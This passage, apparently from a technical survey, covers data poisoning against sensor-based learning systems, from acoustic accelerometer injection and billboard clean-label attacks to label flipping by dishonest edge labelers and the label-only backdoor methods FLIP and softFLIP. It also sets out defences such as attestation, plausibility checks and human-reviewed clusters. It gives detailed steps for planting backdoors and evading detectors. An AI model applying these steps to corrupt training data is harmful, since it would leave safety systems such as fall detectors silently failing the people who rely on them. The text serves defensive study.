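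Altering what reaches a sensor may take very little equipment. In April 2026 the betting site Polymarket was settling bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris with readings from a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* (The Straits Times) reports that the reading jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes on the evening of 15 April. A similar jump had occurred on 6 April. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports winnings of $14,000 and $20,000 on the two days and a complaint to the airport police by Météo-France, the national weather service. Some weather enthusiasts suspected that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, in which case the sensor would have correctly measured the heated air around it, but the cause was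 still unconfirmed. The apparent target was a bet, but a forecasting model trained on that station's data would learn from the same misleading readings.

### The accelerometer experiment

In *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024) used sound to poison a model through its sensor. They attacked a detector that learns a factory machine's normal vibration and flags anything else as a fault. The detector measures vibration with a MEMS accelerometer, a chip containing a microscopic weight on springs. Sound at the right frequency makes the weight resonate, so the chip registers movement that the machine never made.

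The detector takes 100 readings a second and converts 800 of them, or eight seconds of movement, into a frequency spectrum *x*. A small neural network called an autoencoder then tries to reproduce the spectrum from only ten hidden values:

$$y = G(x\alpha + b)\,\beta$$

Here *G* is a fixed function, and α and *b* keep their initial values. Training adjusts only β, using one sample at a time without storing old ones, so it can run on small hardware. The network reproduces spectra well only when they resemble its training data. When the difference between *x* and *y* exceeds a threshold, the detector reports a fault.

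A machine may have several normal modes, so the detector can hold several autoencoders, called instances. It keeps the average spectrum of an instance's training data and compares it with a running average of the spectra that arrive afterwards:

$$C_{\text{test}} \leftarrow \frac{N\, C_{\text{test}} + x}{N + 1}$$

*N* is the number of spectra already in the running average. If the two averages drift too far apart during the training phase, the detector treats the change as a new normal mode and trains another instance. When it later looks for faults, it uses whichever instance reproduces the current spectrum best, so a vibration passes as normal if any one instance has learned it.

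Ino and colleagues glued two identical cooling fans together, put the accelerometer on top and attached a weight to one blade of the upper fan. They ran only the lower fan to represent normal operation and only the upper fan to represent a fault, which added a peak at 2.88 Hz to the spectrum. During the training phase, only the lower fan ran, but a speaker played a tone that produced a similar peak in the accelerometer's readings. The averages drifted apart, and the detector trained a second instance on the false vibration. The attacker then switched the speaker off.

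When the unbalanced fan later ran, the second instance reproduced its spectrum well and the detector classified it as normal, whereas a detector trained without the attack classified it as abnormal. The poisoned detector still recognised the healthy fan because the first instance had not changed, so a routine check on a healthy machine would have found nothing wrong.

*A Feasibility Study of Data Poisoning against On-device Learning Edge AI* (2024), an earlier test by the same team, poisoned a detector that used a single model, and that detector also missed the fault. The newer version was meant to cope better with changing conditions, but it creates instances automatically, which gave the attacker a new way to attack it.

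The tone had a frequency of 2,806.6 Hz, almost a thousand times that of the false peak. The probable link is aliasing, the effect that makes wheels in films seem to turn slowly. A sensor that takes *f*ₛ readings a second records a tone of frequency *f* as if its frequency were

$$f_{\text{alias}} = |f - k f_s|,$$

where *k* is the whole number nearest to *f*/*f*ₛ. At exactly 100 readings a second, the false peak would be at 6.6 Hz. A sensor clock running 0.34% fast would put it at 2.9 Hz. It would also put the peak from a 3,000 Hz tone at 10.2 Hz, close to the 11 Hz or so that the team measured in a separate test. If this explanation is right, an attacker has to tune the tone to the individual sensor, which is much easier for a research team that can see the readings.

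The scenario also assumes that the user checks neither the readings nor the progress of training. A user who knew the machine had only one mode might wonder why the detector had learned two. The attacker has to be nearby during training and know in advance what the fault looks like. Ino and colleagues also point out that the attack needs a system that learns after installation. In their experiment, they set the fault threshold by hand and ran the detector's calculations on a PC. They used an audible tone because ultrasound, which a real attacker would prefer, affected the accelerometer less. They tested only one kind of fault and reported no success rate. They plan to try other setups.

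Industrial detectors that retrain while in use can be open to a slower attack. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) and *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) both study detectors that periodically retrain on a plant's own sensor values. The attacker falsifies some of those values so that the retrained detector will later accept, for example, a false water level. The detector keeps monitoring during the attack, so the poisoned values must not set off an alarm. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, the attacker can add them gradually, with each retraining making the next step look more normal. The accelerometer attack did not have to be gradual, because a large change during the training phase caused the detector to learn instead of raising an alarm.

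### Light, radio, lidar and satellite positioning

Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bait and Switch*, poisoned a camera-based model by changing the scenery. They trained a classifier to recognise traffic lights in one town in a driving simulator. It was 99.6% accurate there but only 65.5% in a second town, so it needed retraining on images from that town. The attacker put electronic billboards beside some of the traffic lights there and showed a different animal for each colour. Honest people labelled the images, but the classifier learned to rely partly on the animals. After training, the attacker changed which animal appeared with each colour.

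Retraining without the attack raised accuracy in the second town to 98.3%. With billboards at three of the town's 37 traffic lights, accuracy fell to 77% after the swap, and with billboards at all 37 it fell to 34%, about the same as guessing among three colours. The false association also carried over to other junctions. When the attacker used different locations after training, three poisoned lights still reduced accuracy to 85%.

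This attack is clean-label poisoning without access to the data set, since every image showed what was in front of the camera and every label was correct. However, it has been shown only in simulation, and a real attacker would have to synchronize the billboards with the lights during data collection and control the billboards again later.

Most research on physical signals has dealt with false input to finished systems. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks that use signals a sensor was never meant to measure. Some of these signals are outside the sensor's normal range, such as ultrasound reaching a microphone, and others are of a different physical kind, such as laser light that moves a microphone's membrane. The table gives the conditions for the main types of injection.

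| Signal and target | Demonstrated range | Does the attacker need details of the sensor? |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound at microphones | Up to about 20 m | No |
| Sound or ultrasound at motion sensors and similar parts | Up to 7.7 m | Yes, its resonant frequency |
| Laser at cameras and other light sensors | More than 10 m | No |
| Laser at microphones | Up to 25 m | No |
| Radio waves at circuits and wires | Generally short, often 10 cm or less | Yes, the frequencies its wires pick up |
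| Signals sent through power cables | More than 10 m in some cases | Yes, the frequencies that get through |

Some handheld lasers that cost less than $100 can blind a camera, although aiming one steadily from a distance often requires a fixed mount. Radio attacks often need bulky equipment costing thousands of dollars. Attacks through wiring can avoid the problem of range. *PowerRadio* (2024) describes one that alters sensor readings from another room through a wall socket.

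In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) aimed radio waves at the cable between a camera sensor and a small computer. This added noise and coloured stripes to the images, but in their setup the visible effect disappeared at a distance of 20 cm. Such interference can mislead a trained vision model, but they did not use the altered images for training.

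Several backdoor attacks poison the training data digitally and use a physical trigger only after the model is trained. In *LaserGuider* (2024), the attacker poisons the training set with a digital version of a laser trigger, then shines a real laser pointer at a traffic sign. In *Experimental Study of Fault Injection Attack on Image Sensor Interface*, Oyama, Okura and colleagues (2022) start with a model trained on poisoned images and trigger its backdoor by electrically disturbing the camera's data connection. *Mirage* (2026) targets lidar, which maps surroundings with laser pulses. The attacker adds correctly labelled samples of objects carrying a special patch to the training set, and later fixes a physical patch to a real object.

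The lidar and GPS spoofing attacks that Xiao and colleagues describe also affect finished systems, and neither went on to corrupt training. In one, false lidar points misled an object detector. The other targeted an automated driving system that combined GPS, lidar and motion sensors. When the lidar and motion estimates were uncertain, GPS dominated the combined result, so a false GPS signal could control the vehicle's estimated position.

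*SenTrojan* (2026) observes that signal attacks often work on only one type of sensor and that their effects are hard to sustain once the signal stops. The accelerometer attack made its effects last after the signal stopped by poisoning the model.

### Replacing or moving a sensor

An attacker who can open the case may replace the sensor with one that responds differently, or with a chip that supplies prepared values. In the accelerometer experiment, the sensor sent its readings to the controller over I2C, a simple connection common in small electronics. I2C has no built-in way to verify which chip is sending data, so a substitute that uses the same address and message format can pass for the original.

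One remedy is to put a secret key in the sensor. An image sensor from a project funded by the Japanese agency JST attaches a message authentication code to each image, a short value that depends on both the image and the key. A replacement sensor without the key cannot produce valid codes, and altering an image on its way to the processor makes its code invalid. This method requires extra circuitry in the sensor and a secure way to install and manage the keys.

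An attacker can corrupt data without any electronics work by moving a sensor, such as by taking a thermometer from the shade to a sunny wall or putting a fall detector on a dog. The device still works, and its readings arrive under the right identity. Even small changes of position can matter. Xiao and colleagues learned from system developers that vibration sensors mounted at certain points on a circuit board gave inaccurate readings because the board resonated. Those errors were accidental, but someone who deliberately moved a sensor could cause a similar error in every later record.

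Moving a device may cause a sudden, lasting change in its data, which the cloud trainer can look for. A repair or a new wearer can cause the same change, so the trainer also needs a record of when people installed, moved or serviced the device. Authenticating the sensor does not reveal a move, because the sensor keeps the same valid key in its new location.

### Changing firmware or extracting keys

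An attacker who opens the case may be able to connect to a debugging port that the manufacturer left active, or read and rewrite the memory chip directly. Sen and Dasgupta warn that malicious firmware can alter the memory where a device holds its sensor readings. The device then still signs the false readings, as it would after a remote compromise.

A stolen key is even more convenient because the attacker no longer needs the device. A program on another computer can use the key to sign invented records as if they came from that device. The damage depends partly on how the manufacturer issued the keys. If all 100 wearables in the example fleet share one key, extracting it from a single wearable lets the attacker impersonate them all, whereas if each has its own key, the attacker can impersonate only the wearable they opened.

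*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from physical signs of a computation, such as its timing or electromagnetic emissions. Someone with the right equipment and enough time near a chip may therefore be able to extract its key, even if the chip never outputs it.

### Secure boot, attestation and tamper detection

Secure boot prevents a device from starting with unauthorised firmware. When the device powers on, the processor runs a short program from read-only memory. This program uses the manufacturer's public key to check the digital signature on the bootloader, which runs next. The bootloader then checks the main firmware in the same way, and the device stops if either check fails. Old firmware also has a valid signature, so the device needs a version counter to stop an attacker from reinstalling a release with known flaws.

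Protected key storage keeps the device's private key in a separate secure component, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The processor sends data to this component and receives a signature, but never the key. An attacker who controls the firmware can still get false readings signed while the device is running, but cannot simply copy the key to another computer.

Remote attestation lets the cloud check which software a device started with. As the device starts, it computes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each software component before running it. It combines these into a single value *h*:

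$$h \leftarrow H\big(h \,\Vert\, H(\text{component})\big)$$

*H* is the hash function and the double bar means "joined to". The cloud then sends a random number *r*, and the secure component signs it together with *h*:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_k(r \,\Vert\, h)$$

The cloud checks the signature, confirms that *r* is the number it just sent, and compares *h* with the value for approved firmware. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. Changed firmware gives a different *h*, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in approved software after startup may leave *h* unchanged.

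Tamper detection can use a switch that registers when the case is opened and a fine wire mesh that breaks when someone drills through it. The device can then erase its keys or report the event. The detector needs its own power to work while the device is off, and an ordinary repair may trigger it.

Sen and Dasgupta note that attestation adds network traffic and depends on careful key management, and that many microcontrollers lack secure areas for running sensitive code. They suggest light protection on sensors and stronger protection on gateways. This is practical for cheap hardware, but the sensors, where the data originate, get the weakest protection.

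Even a device that passes every one of these checks can sign a false measurement. Suppose that the true acceleration is *s* and a sound adds a disturbance *e*. The accelerometer outputs

$$m = s + e,$$

and the device signs *m*. The signature covers only *m* and gives no information about *e*. The speaker in the accelerometer experiment left the firmware, keys and case alone, so secure boot, attestation and tamper detection would all have found the device in order. An authentication code from the sensor itself would not have helped either, because the sound acted on the moving weight before the chip produced any data.

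### Redundant sensors and plausibility checks

A second sensor can expose a false measurement if the attacker's signal affects it differently. Xiao and colleagues note that different types of motion sensor usually have different resonant frequencies, so one tone is unlikely to disturb them all equally. Using a different sampling rate for the second sensor may also help. By the aliasing formula, a sensor taking 130 readings a second would record the 2,806.6 Hz tone at about 53 Hz, while both sensors would record a real 2.88 Hz vibration at 2.88 Hz. Randomly varying the time between readings is cheaper and would spread the false peak over many frequencies.

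Redundant sensors offer no protection against a weakness they share. For example, a signal in the power supply can reach every sensor connected to it. The temperature spikes in Paris illustrate a related problem. A meteorologist quoted by The Straits Times said that humidity at the station fell abruptly at around the same time as the temperature jumped on 15 April. Heating air lowers its relative humidity, so a heater would change both readings in a physically consistent way, and comparing only those two might reveal nothing wrong. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that no neighbouring station recorded either temperature spike, which is stronger evidence of a local disturbance. The neighbouring stations were a useful check because of their distance from the affected one, but that distance also means that some real local differences will look suspicious.

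Xiao and colleagues rate redundant sensors high on deployment cost, inconvenience and maintenance. Adding a motion sensor to a drone, for instance, means changing its circuit board and its control software. They suggest building several sensing elements with different resonant frequencies into one accelerometer, which would avoid some of that work.

Cameras may already contain a suitable check. Many image sensors have covered pixels that never receive light and serve to set the black level. Zhang and colleagues used such pixels to detect radio interference, since a bright value there cannot come from the scene. If an attack raises a covered pixel's value by δ, and *N* gives the probability that ordinary noise stays below a given value, the chance that *r* rows all stay below the alarm threshold θ is

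$$\big(N(\theta - \delta)\big)^r.$$

If each row independently has a 90% chance of escaping detection, an attack on 50 rows has only a 0.5% chance. On the main sensor in the tests, the method could hold both false alarms and missed attacks to 2.7%. It needs no new hardware, but most commercial sensors do not give users access to these pixels, so Zhang and colleagues imitated them by covering ordinary ones. The check would miss the billboards in *Bait and Switch* because they reached the camera as ordinary light.

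Plausibility checks compare a reading with what physics and past behaviour allow. They suit slowly changing quantities such as air temperature, where a rise of five degrees in 12 minutes stands out. Falls are harder to check, because a real fall is sudden and rare, like the readings such a check would reject. If the cloud trainer deletes every implausible window, the fall detector may lose its most useful training examples. Holding those windows for human review avoids this, but the reviewer must then decide which were falls.

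## Edge labelers

A dishonest edge labeler, such as a reviewer who decides which windows of movement data show real falls, can corrupt the training data without tampering with a sensor.

### Who assigns the labels

In SmartFall, the wearers label their own data by answering the watch's question. Other systems pay annotators, who might watch video of volunteers and mark when each movement starts and ends. An edge node can also label data by applying a rule, such as "fall" whenever ten seconds of stillness follow a sharp jolt, or by using an older model to predict the label.

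*Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (Singha, Bi and colleagues, 2024) studies a system that recognises hand gestures from radar reflections, and lists who could deliberately mislabel its training data. These include the people who record and label the signals, members of the public or online platforms that supply ready-labelled recordings, and an outside company hired to train the model. A competitor might pay them, or they might want to extort the operator. An employee who edits labels already stored in the cloud is an insider rather than an edge labeler.

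A wearer who lies affects the records of one device, but an annotator, a rule or a labelling model usually labels data from many. In the example fleet, a bad labeller at an edge node can mislabel readings from all 25 wearables behind it, even if every wearable works correctly. The wearables' signatures don't protect the labels, because the node adds them after the readings are signed. Remote attestation of the node would reveal a changed labelling program, but not a dishonest human annotator. It would also miss a changed jolt threshold if the threshold is in a settings file that the hash leaves out.

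Wrong labels on motion data are also hard to spot. Saeed, Spathis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning under Label Noise through Few-Shot Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* that a person can label a video by watching it, but wearable readings lack such obvious cues. Singha and colleagues describe the same problem with radar. Anyone can see that a cat photo labeled "dog" is mislabeled, but few people could tell the radar heatmap of a push from that of a pull.

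### When a labeler hides some of the falls

Suppose that a window with readings *x* shows a real fall with probability *p*(*x*). For most windows, *p* is close to 0 or 1. For some it lies in between, because dropping heavily into an armchair can produce the same readings as a soft fall. A labeler now changes a fraction *r* of the falls, picked at random, to "no fall" and leaves all other labels alone. Among windows with readings *x*, the share with the label "fall" becomes

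$$q(x) = (1 - r)\,p(x).$$

A classifier with enough training data learns *q*, because it sees only the labels. It reports a fall when *q*(*x*) is above 1/2, which means

$$p(x) > \frac{1}{2(1 - r)}.$$

With unpoisoned labels, the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.505 at *r* = 0.01 and 0.667 at *r* = 0.25. It reaches 1 at *r* = 0.5, so the classifier never reports a fall, however clear the readings are.

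In the example fleet, if falls are spread evenly, one wearer who answers "no" after every real fall produces *r* = 0.01, and an edge node that labels every fall "no fall" produces *r* = 0.25. If a tenth of all records are falls, the node has to change only 2,500 labels, a poison fraction of 2.5%.

The harm depends on how many real falls are ambiguous. At a threshold of 0.667, the detector still catches a hard fall with *p* near 1, but it misses every window with *p* between 0.5 and 0.667. Those windows probably include many slumps and slow slides, which are already difficult to detect. At a threshold of 0.505, almost nothing changes. A cloud trainer who knew *r* could undo the damage by lowering the classifier's cutoff from 0.5 to (1 − *r*)/2, or 0.375 for the corrupt node. Lowering the cutoff when there was no attack would cause extra false alarms.

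Uniform random flips have a different effect. If the labeler reverses every label with the same probability *r*, whether it was "fall" or "no fall", then

$$q(x) = (1 - r)\,p(x) + r\,\bigl(1 - p(x)\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2r)\left(p(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

As long as *r* is below 1/2, *q* is above 1/2 exactly when *p* is, so the threshold stays at 0.5. The flips still make the classifier less certain and the pattern harder to learn. At *r* = 0.25, *q* is half as far from 1/2 as it was, and the classifier needs roughly four times as many examples to learn which side of the threshold a window is on. With plenty of data, a labeler who wants the classifier to miss falls therefore does better by changing labels in only one direction.

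Both calculations assume that a window's readings don't reveal which labeler handled it, but often they do. The 25 wearables behind the corrupt node might be a different model of watch, or belong to residents of one care home who all move slowly. For a given window, let *s* be the share of windows with similar readings that came through the corrupt node, which relabels all its falls. The formula above then holds with *s* in place of *r*. If the readings reveal nothing about the labeler, *s* is 0.25 and everyone's threshold rises to 0.667. If they identify the node's wearers perfectly, *s* is 1 for those 25 people and 0 for the other 75. The detector misses every fall once *s* reaches 0.5, so it never raises an alarm for the 25, while it works normally for the 75.

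A routine accuracy test may not reveal this. If the cloud trainer sets aside some of the fleet's records for testing, the corrupt node will have labelled a quarter of them. When the model misses a fall by one of that node's wearers, its output matches the false label and counts as correct. The test needs labels that the corrupt node did not produce.

### How much accuracy label flipping costs

Shahid and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how much flipped labels damage models trained on wearable data. They used UCI, the closed data set of 30 filmed volunteers, who carried a smartphone while walking, climbing and descending stairs, sitting, standing and lying down. Three quarters of the volunteers supplied the training data, and the rest supplied the test data. The team flipped between 1% and 30% of the training labels, then trained a neural network, a decision tree, a random forest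 and XGBoost, which also combines many trees. With 1% of the labels flipped, the models lost at most three points of accuracy. With 5% flipped, the neural network's accuracy fell from 94% to 77%, and with 15% flipped, it fell to 39%.

As designed, the attack picks records at random, gives each a random wrong label, trains a model, and repeats this to find the set of flips that does the most harm. In the experiment, the team stopped after one try to save time. The results therefore show the effect of random flipping and can be compared with experiments on accidental labelling errors.

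Saeed and colleagues trained a neural network on another set of smartphone data with six activities. With 20% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 85.6%. On three medical tasks (sleep stages, heart rhythms and disturbances in brain recordings), the same error rate lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 7.5 points. Singha and colleagues found a larger effect on 6,300 radar recordings of six gestures, where randomly changing 20% of the labels cut accuracy from about 96% to around 70%.

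| Experiment | Correct labels | 5% wrong | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahid and colleagues, neural network | 94% | 77% | 27% | not tested |
| Shahid and colleagues, random forest | 92% | 84% | 45% | not tested |
| Saeed and colleagues, smartphone activities | 89.2% | not tested | 85.6% | 70.3% |
| Singha and colleagues, radar gestures | 96.4% | not reported | about 70% | not reported |

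The drop from 94% to 77% with 5% of labels flipped is therefore not typical, and the results at higher rates are hard to explain. With 30% of labels flipped, the four models of Shahid and colleagues scored between 18% and 27%. Guessing among six activities would give about 17%, but a program that copied the label of the most similar training window would copy a correct one about 70% of the time. Something other than random flipping probably contributed, perhaps an unreported detail of the setup or a mistake. The paper is still useful as the first demonstration on such data, but a designer should not rely on its numbers.

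Accuracy depends on how the wrong labels are distributed as well as on how many there are. When Saeed and colleagues confined the errors to particular pairs of classes, accuracy at 40% wrong labels was 62.0% instead of 70.3%. This fits the smaller lead that the correct label has when all the errors go to one class. If 40% of "upstairs" windows are labeled "walking", the correct label leads by only 60 to 40. If the errors are spread evenly over five other activities, it leads each of them by 60 to 8, and it stays ahead until five sixths of the labels are wrong.

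Singha and colleagues found the reverse order. Random flips did the most damage, followed by flips between gestures with similar paths, such as push and pull, and then by flips between dissimilar gestures. The random attack affected all six gestures while the others affected only a few, which may explain the difference. They also tested a model trained with contrastive learning, which pulls examples with the same label together and pushes the rest apart. Its accuracy on clean data was 97.9%, higher than the ordinary model's, but its accuracy fell faster under attack because each wrong label spoils many comparisons. They suggest that an attacker might still prefer flips between similar gestures, because these are easier to pass off as honest mistakes.

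### Backdoors from labels alone

An ordinary backdoor attack adds a trigger to the training data, which an edge labeler cannot do without control over the readings. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that their attack, FLIP, can plant a backdoor by changing only the labels of training images.

The attacker first trains a model privately on a conventionally poisoned copy of the data, with the trigger in the images, and saves its parameters along the way. At step *k* of this training, the parameters move from θₖ to θₖ₊₁. The attacker then looks for labels that would make one step on the *unaltered* images end in nearly the same place. If that step ends at φₖ₊₁, the attacker adjusts the labels to minimise

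$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \varphi_{k+1} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k \rVert^2}.$$

The labels found this way are probabilities, such as 60% "deer" and 40% "truck". For each image, the attacker subtracts the correct label's score from the highest wrong label's score, then flips the labels of the images with the largest differences. A victim who trains on the original images and the resulting labels gets a model that behaves much like the private backdoored one.

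Jha and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. The trigger, a faint wave pattern over the whole image, was meant to make the model classify trucks as deer. With 500 flipped labels (1%), the model classified 87.2% of trucks with the trigger as deer. With 1,000 (2%), it classified 99.4% as deer, while its accuracy on ordinary photos fell only from 92.4% to 90.7%. Flipping the labels of random trucks, or of the trucks that most resembled the trigger, took about ten times as many flips. A trigger of three altered pixels was much harder to plant and succeeded only 29.9% of the time with 1,500 flips.

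The attacker does not need to know which model the victim will train. Labels designed for one network worked 98% of the time on a larger related network, although the rate fell to 40% when the victim adjusted only the last layer of a large pretrained model. Knowing the training data mattered more. In most of the successful attacks by Jha and colleagues, the attacker had access to all of it, and the attack weakened gradually as the attacker saw less.

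In the example fleet, 2% of the data would be 2,000 labels, or 8% of those that one edge node assigns. The node would probably need more than that, because it receives only a quarter of the data. The experiments also used only images. To exploit such a backdoor in a fall detector, the attacker would later have to produce the trigger at the wearer's wrist, which a remote labeler may be unable to do.

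### Poisoning a labeler that is itself a model

Automatic labelling is cheap, and it gives an attacker two targets: the labelling model and the readings it labels.

An edge node may use a large, accurate "teacher" model to label data for a smaller "student". People long regarded this arrangement as a defence, because an ordinary backdoor in the teacher does not reach the student if the data being labelled does not contain the trigger. Jha and colleagues confirmed this with a teacher that responded to the trigger 99.9% of the time and a student that did so 0.2% of the time. They then used FLIP's probabilities as the teacher's output, without rounding them to single labels. This version, softFLIP, carried the backdoor into the student and was stronger than FLIP, because an attacker can adjust probabilities more finely than single labels. A cloud trainer can block softFLIP by accepting only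 single labels from edge nodes, but ordinary FLIP still works.

The readings are the easier target for someone who controls only an end device. In semi-supervised learning, a model trains on a small labelled set, predicts labels for a much larger unlabelled set, and then trains on those predictions. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes an attack that adds a sequence of misleading unlabelled examples, which lead the model to mislabel a chosen input. On a wearable, the sequence might start with a window of readings that the model correctly labels "sitting" and change gradually until it matches a particular fall, with each "sitting" label making the model more likely to label the next window the same way.

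The attack needed control of 0.1% of the unlabelled data. In the example fleet, that is 100 records, a tenth of what one wearable contributes. The more accurate training methods were also easier to attack, presumably because they make better use of unlabelled data, including the attacker's.

Backdoors can enter in the same way. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) points out that the attacker no longer chooses the label of a poisoned sample, because the model guesses it. The attacker therefore has to influence the guess as well as plant the trigger. One way would be to alter motion readings, as Chathoth and Lee did to mislead trained classifiers. Trustworthy labelling limits a hijacked device to clean-label poisoning, and an automatic labeler removes part of that protection.

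### Nearest-neighbour checks

One defence compares each label with the labels of similar records. The relabelling program of Shahid and colleagues does this with records from a trusted set. Using nine neighbours, it restored the neural network's accuracy to 93% when 5% of the labels were flipped and to 89% when 30% were. Even when the trusted set was 5% of the training data, the program assigned the right label more than 90% of the time.

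These results may be too favourable. The method as described replaces every label, so the number of flipped labels should make no difference, yet the reported accuracy falls as more labels are flipped. One explanation is that the program relabelled only the records the team had flipped, which a real defender could not do without knowing which they were. Replacing every label can also make the data worse, for example when 99% of the incoming labels are correct and the program is right only 95% of the time.

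The program also handles ambiguous classes poorly. Sitting and standing produce similar readings, and the models still confused them after relabelling, as they had before the attack. The problem is more serious for falls. If someone slides slowly off a chair and the trusted set has no such fall, the nearest matches will be labelled "sitting", and the program will relabel a real fall as sitting. If a hijacked device invents the readings of a typical fall and labels them "fall", the program accepts them because the label fits the readings.

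A trusted set can be small if the trainer uses it to adjust an already trained model. Saeed and colleagues trained a model on all the noisy labels, adjusted it with 100 expert-checked examples, and averaged the parameters of the two versions. With 40% of the labels wrong, the averaged model recognized activities from smartphone data with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. They simulated the expert by using the data set's original labels. A real expert would need video or some other record of what the wearer was doing.

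Singha and colleagues' system needs no trusted data. It first learns which radar recordings resemble one another, without using the labels. It then compares each label with those of the 250 most similar recordings and trains mainly on the examples that agree. Accuracy stayed above 90% when 40% of the labels were flipped, in every pattern they tried, and when 80% were flipped at random. High accuracy is still possible at 80% because, with six gestures, the correct label remains slightly more common than any single wrong one. Without an attack, the system reached 98.8%, better than either undefended model, probably because it also dropped some poor recordings.

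This method relies on most of the neighbours having honest labels, and a corrupt edge node can prevent that. If the node's 25 wearers move alike, their falls will be one another's nearest neighbours, and all will have the same false label.

How well a check works also depends on how it measures similarity. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested nearest-neighbour checks against FLIP with 3% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped. They scored each check by the probability that it rates a random flipped label as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. On an attack that turned dogs into cats, one check scored 0.546 when it compared images by the features of a model trained on the poisoned labels. That model had learned to treat the flipped images as cats, so they looked normal among the other cats. The same check scored 0.967 with features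 from a public image model that was not trained on those labels.

Dey and Islam had more success comparing each image with the average of every class. After they deleted 6% of the training images and retrained, the truck-to-deer attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 0.2%. On dogs and cats, it fell from 94.7% to 24.3%. A clean model mistakes 6.1% of those dogs for cats, so most of the remaining 24.3% comes from the backdoor. Two other pairs of similar classes also ended at about 24%. The attacker can use dogs that look enough like cats that a flipped label raises no suspicion.

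A better detection score did not reliably mean a safer model. On dogs and cats, an established method called Confident Learning scored 0.959 and the class-average check scored 0.951, but the trigger still worked 67.3% of the time on the model retrained after Confident Learning. The class-average check was the easiest to evade. When the attacker chose label flips to evade it, it found only 1.4% of them, while the cruder neighbour count found 58.5%.

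Finding suitable features may be the hardest part for motion data. The public image model already worked very well on pictures like those in CIFAR-10. Dey and Islam warn that the method might fail on data unlike anything in the model's training, such as data from industrial inspection.

### Clusters checked by people

Checking every label by hand costs too much, but a person can check groups of similar records. *Just a little human intelligence feedback!* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence called LABOR that uses this approach. LABOR trains an ordinary classifier on the suspect data and separately sorts the same data, without using the labels, into one cluster for each class. A person looks at a few samples from each cluster and assigns the cluster a class. LABOR then deletes every record whose predicted class differs from its cluster's class, and the trainer starts again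 with the remaining records.

The person needs to see surprisingly few samples. If a share *c* of a cluster belongs to its main class, the chance that a majority of *n* random samples will show the right name is

$$P = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} c^k (1 - c)^{n-k}.$$

For *c* = 0.8 and *n* = 15, this is 99.6%. Ten classes would take about 150 inspections, compared with 50,000 for all of CIFAR-10.

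Luo and colleagues added a white square and a false label to 1% of the images in CIFAR-10. The LABOR defense cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.67% to 11.70%, and accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.3 percentage points. It deleted 5,253 images to remove at most 500 poisoned ones, so more than 90% of the deleted images were clean. CIFAR-10 has enough images of each class to lose that many with little effect on accuracy, but a fall detector's dataset with 650 recorded falls might not.

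A test on network traffic comes closer to what a dishonest edge labeler would do. In it, 21,630 attack records, chosen by their values on three measurements, were relabelled as harmless but otherwise left unchanged. The trained model then let through 85.6% of such attacks. LABOR reduced that to 6.1% but deleted 37,835 of the 2.8 million records.

LABOR may miss scattered random label flips because it compares the classifier's answer, not the stored label, with the cluster. If the classifier is unaffected by an isolated wrong label, its answer is correct and agrees with the cluster, so the record stays in the data with its wrong label. Comparing the stored label with the cluster as well would catch these flips.

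Ambiguous classes are a bigger obstacle. If sitting and standing end up mixed in one cluster, neither name fits. Falls are rare and varied, so the clustering may scatter them among other movements and leave no fall cluster to name. The person also has to recognise the samples, which is easy with photos or recorded speech but hard with four seconds of acceleration data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that LABOR does not work against clean-label poisoning, because the label fits the content, and they recommend pairing it with a separate method for that.

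### Language models as label checkers

A language model can check a label without a large trusted data set because its training text already includes a great deal about how people move. In *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini stretches of raw sensor readings, each with an activity label, and asked whether the two matched. If the model reported a mismatch, it suggested another label and gave an explanation that a person could review. The readings came from three public data sets of everyday activities.

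With no examples in the prompt, the models had trouble telling similar movements apart. In 14 tests on one data set, each using a false label from a similar activity, GPT-3.5 missed three of the false labels and gave the correct activity as its only answer twice. GPT-4 detected all 14 and corrected 13. With one example of each activity, GPT-4 and Gemini made no errors, but GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to distinguish sitting from standing or going upstairs from going downstairs. With three examples of each, none of the models made errors.

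However, Mithsara and colleagues showed the models only false labels. A program that called every label false would have matched their perfect detection score, although it could not have supplied the right corrections. The false alarm rate is therefore unknown, and it matters a great deal when most labels are correct. Suppose 1,000 of the fleet's 100,000 labels are wrong, and a checker finds all of them but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. It would reject 4,950 correct labels, about five for each wrong one.

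GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 from 2023, so both were several generations old by late 2026. Newer models would probably do better without examples, and the early failures are weak evidence of how they would perform. However, this experiment can't show how often a newer model would reject a correct label, because measuring that requires tests with clean data.

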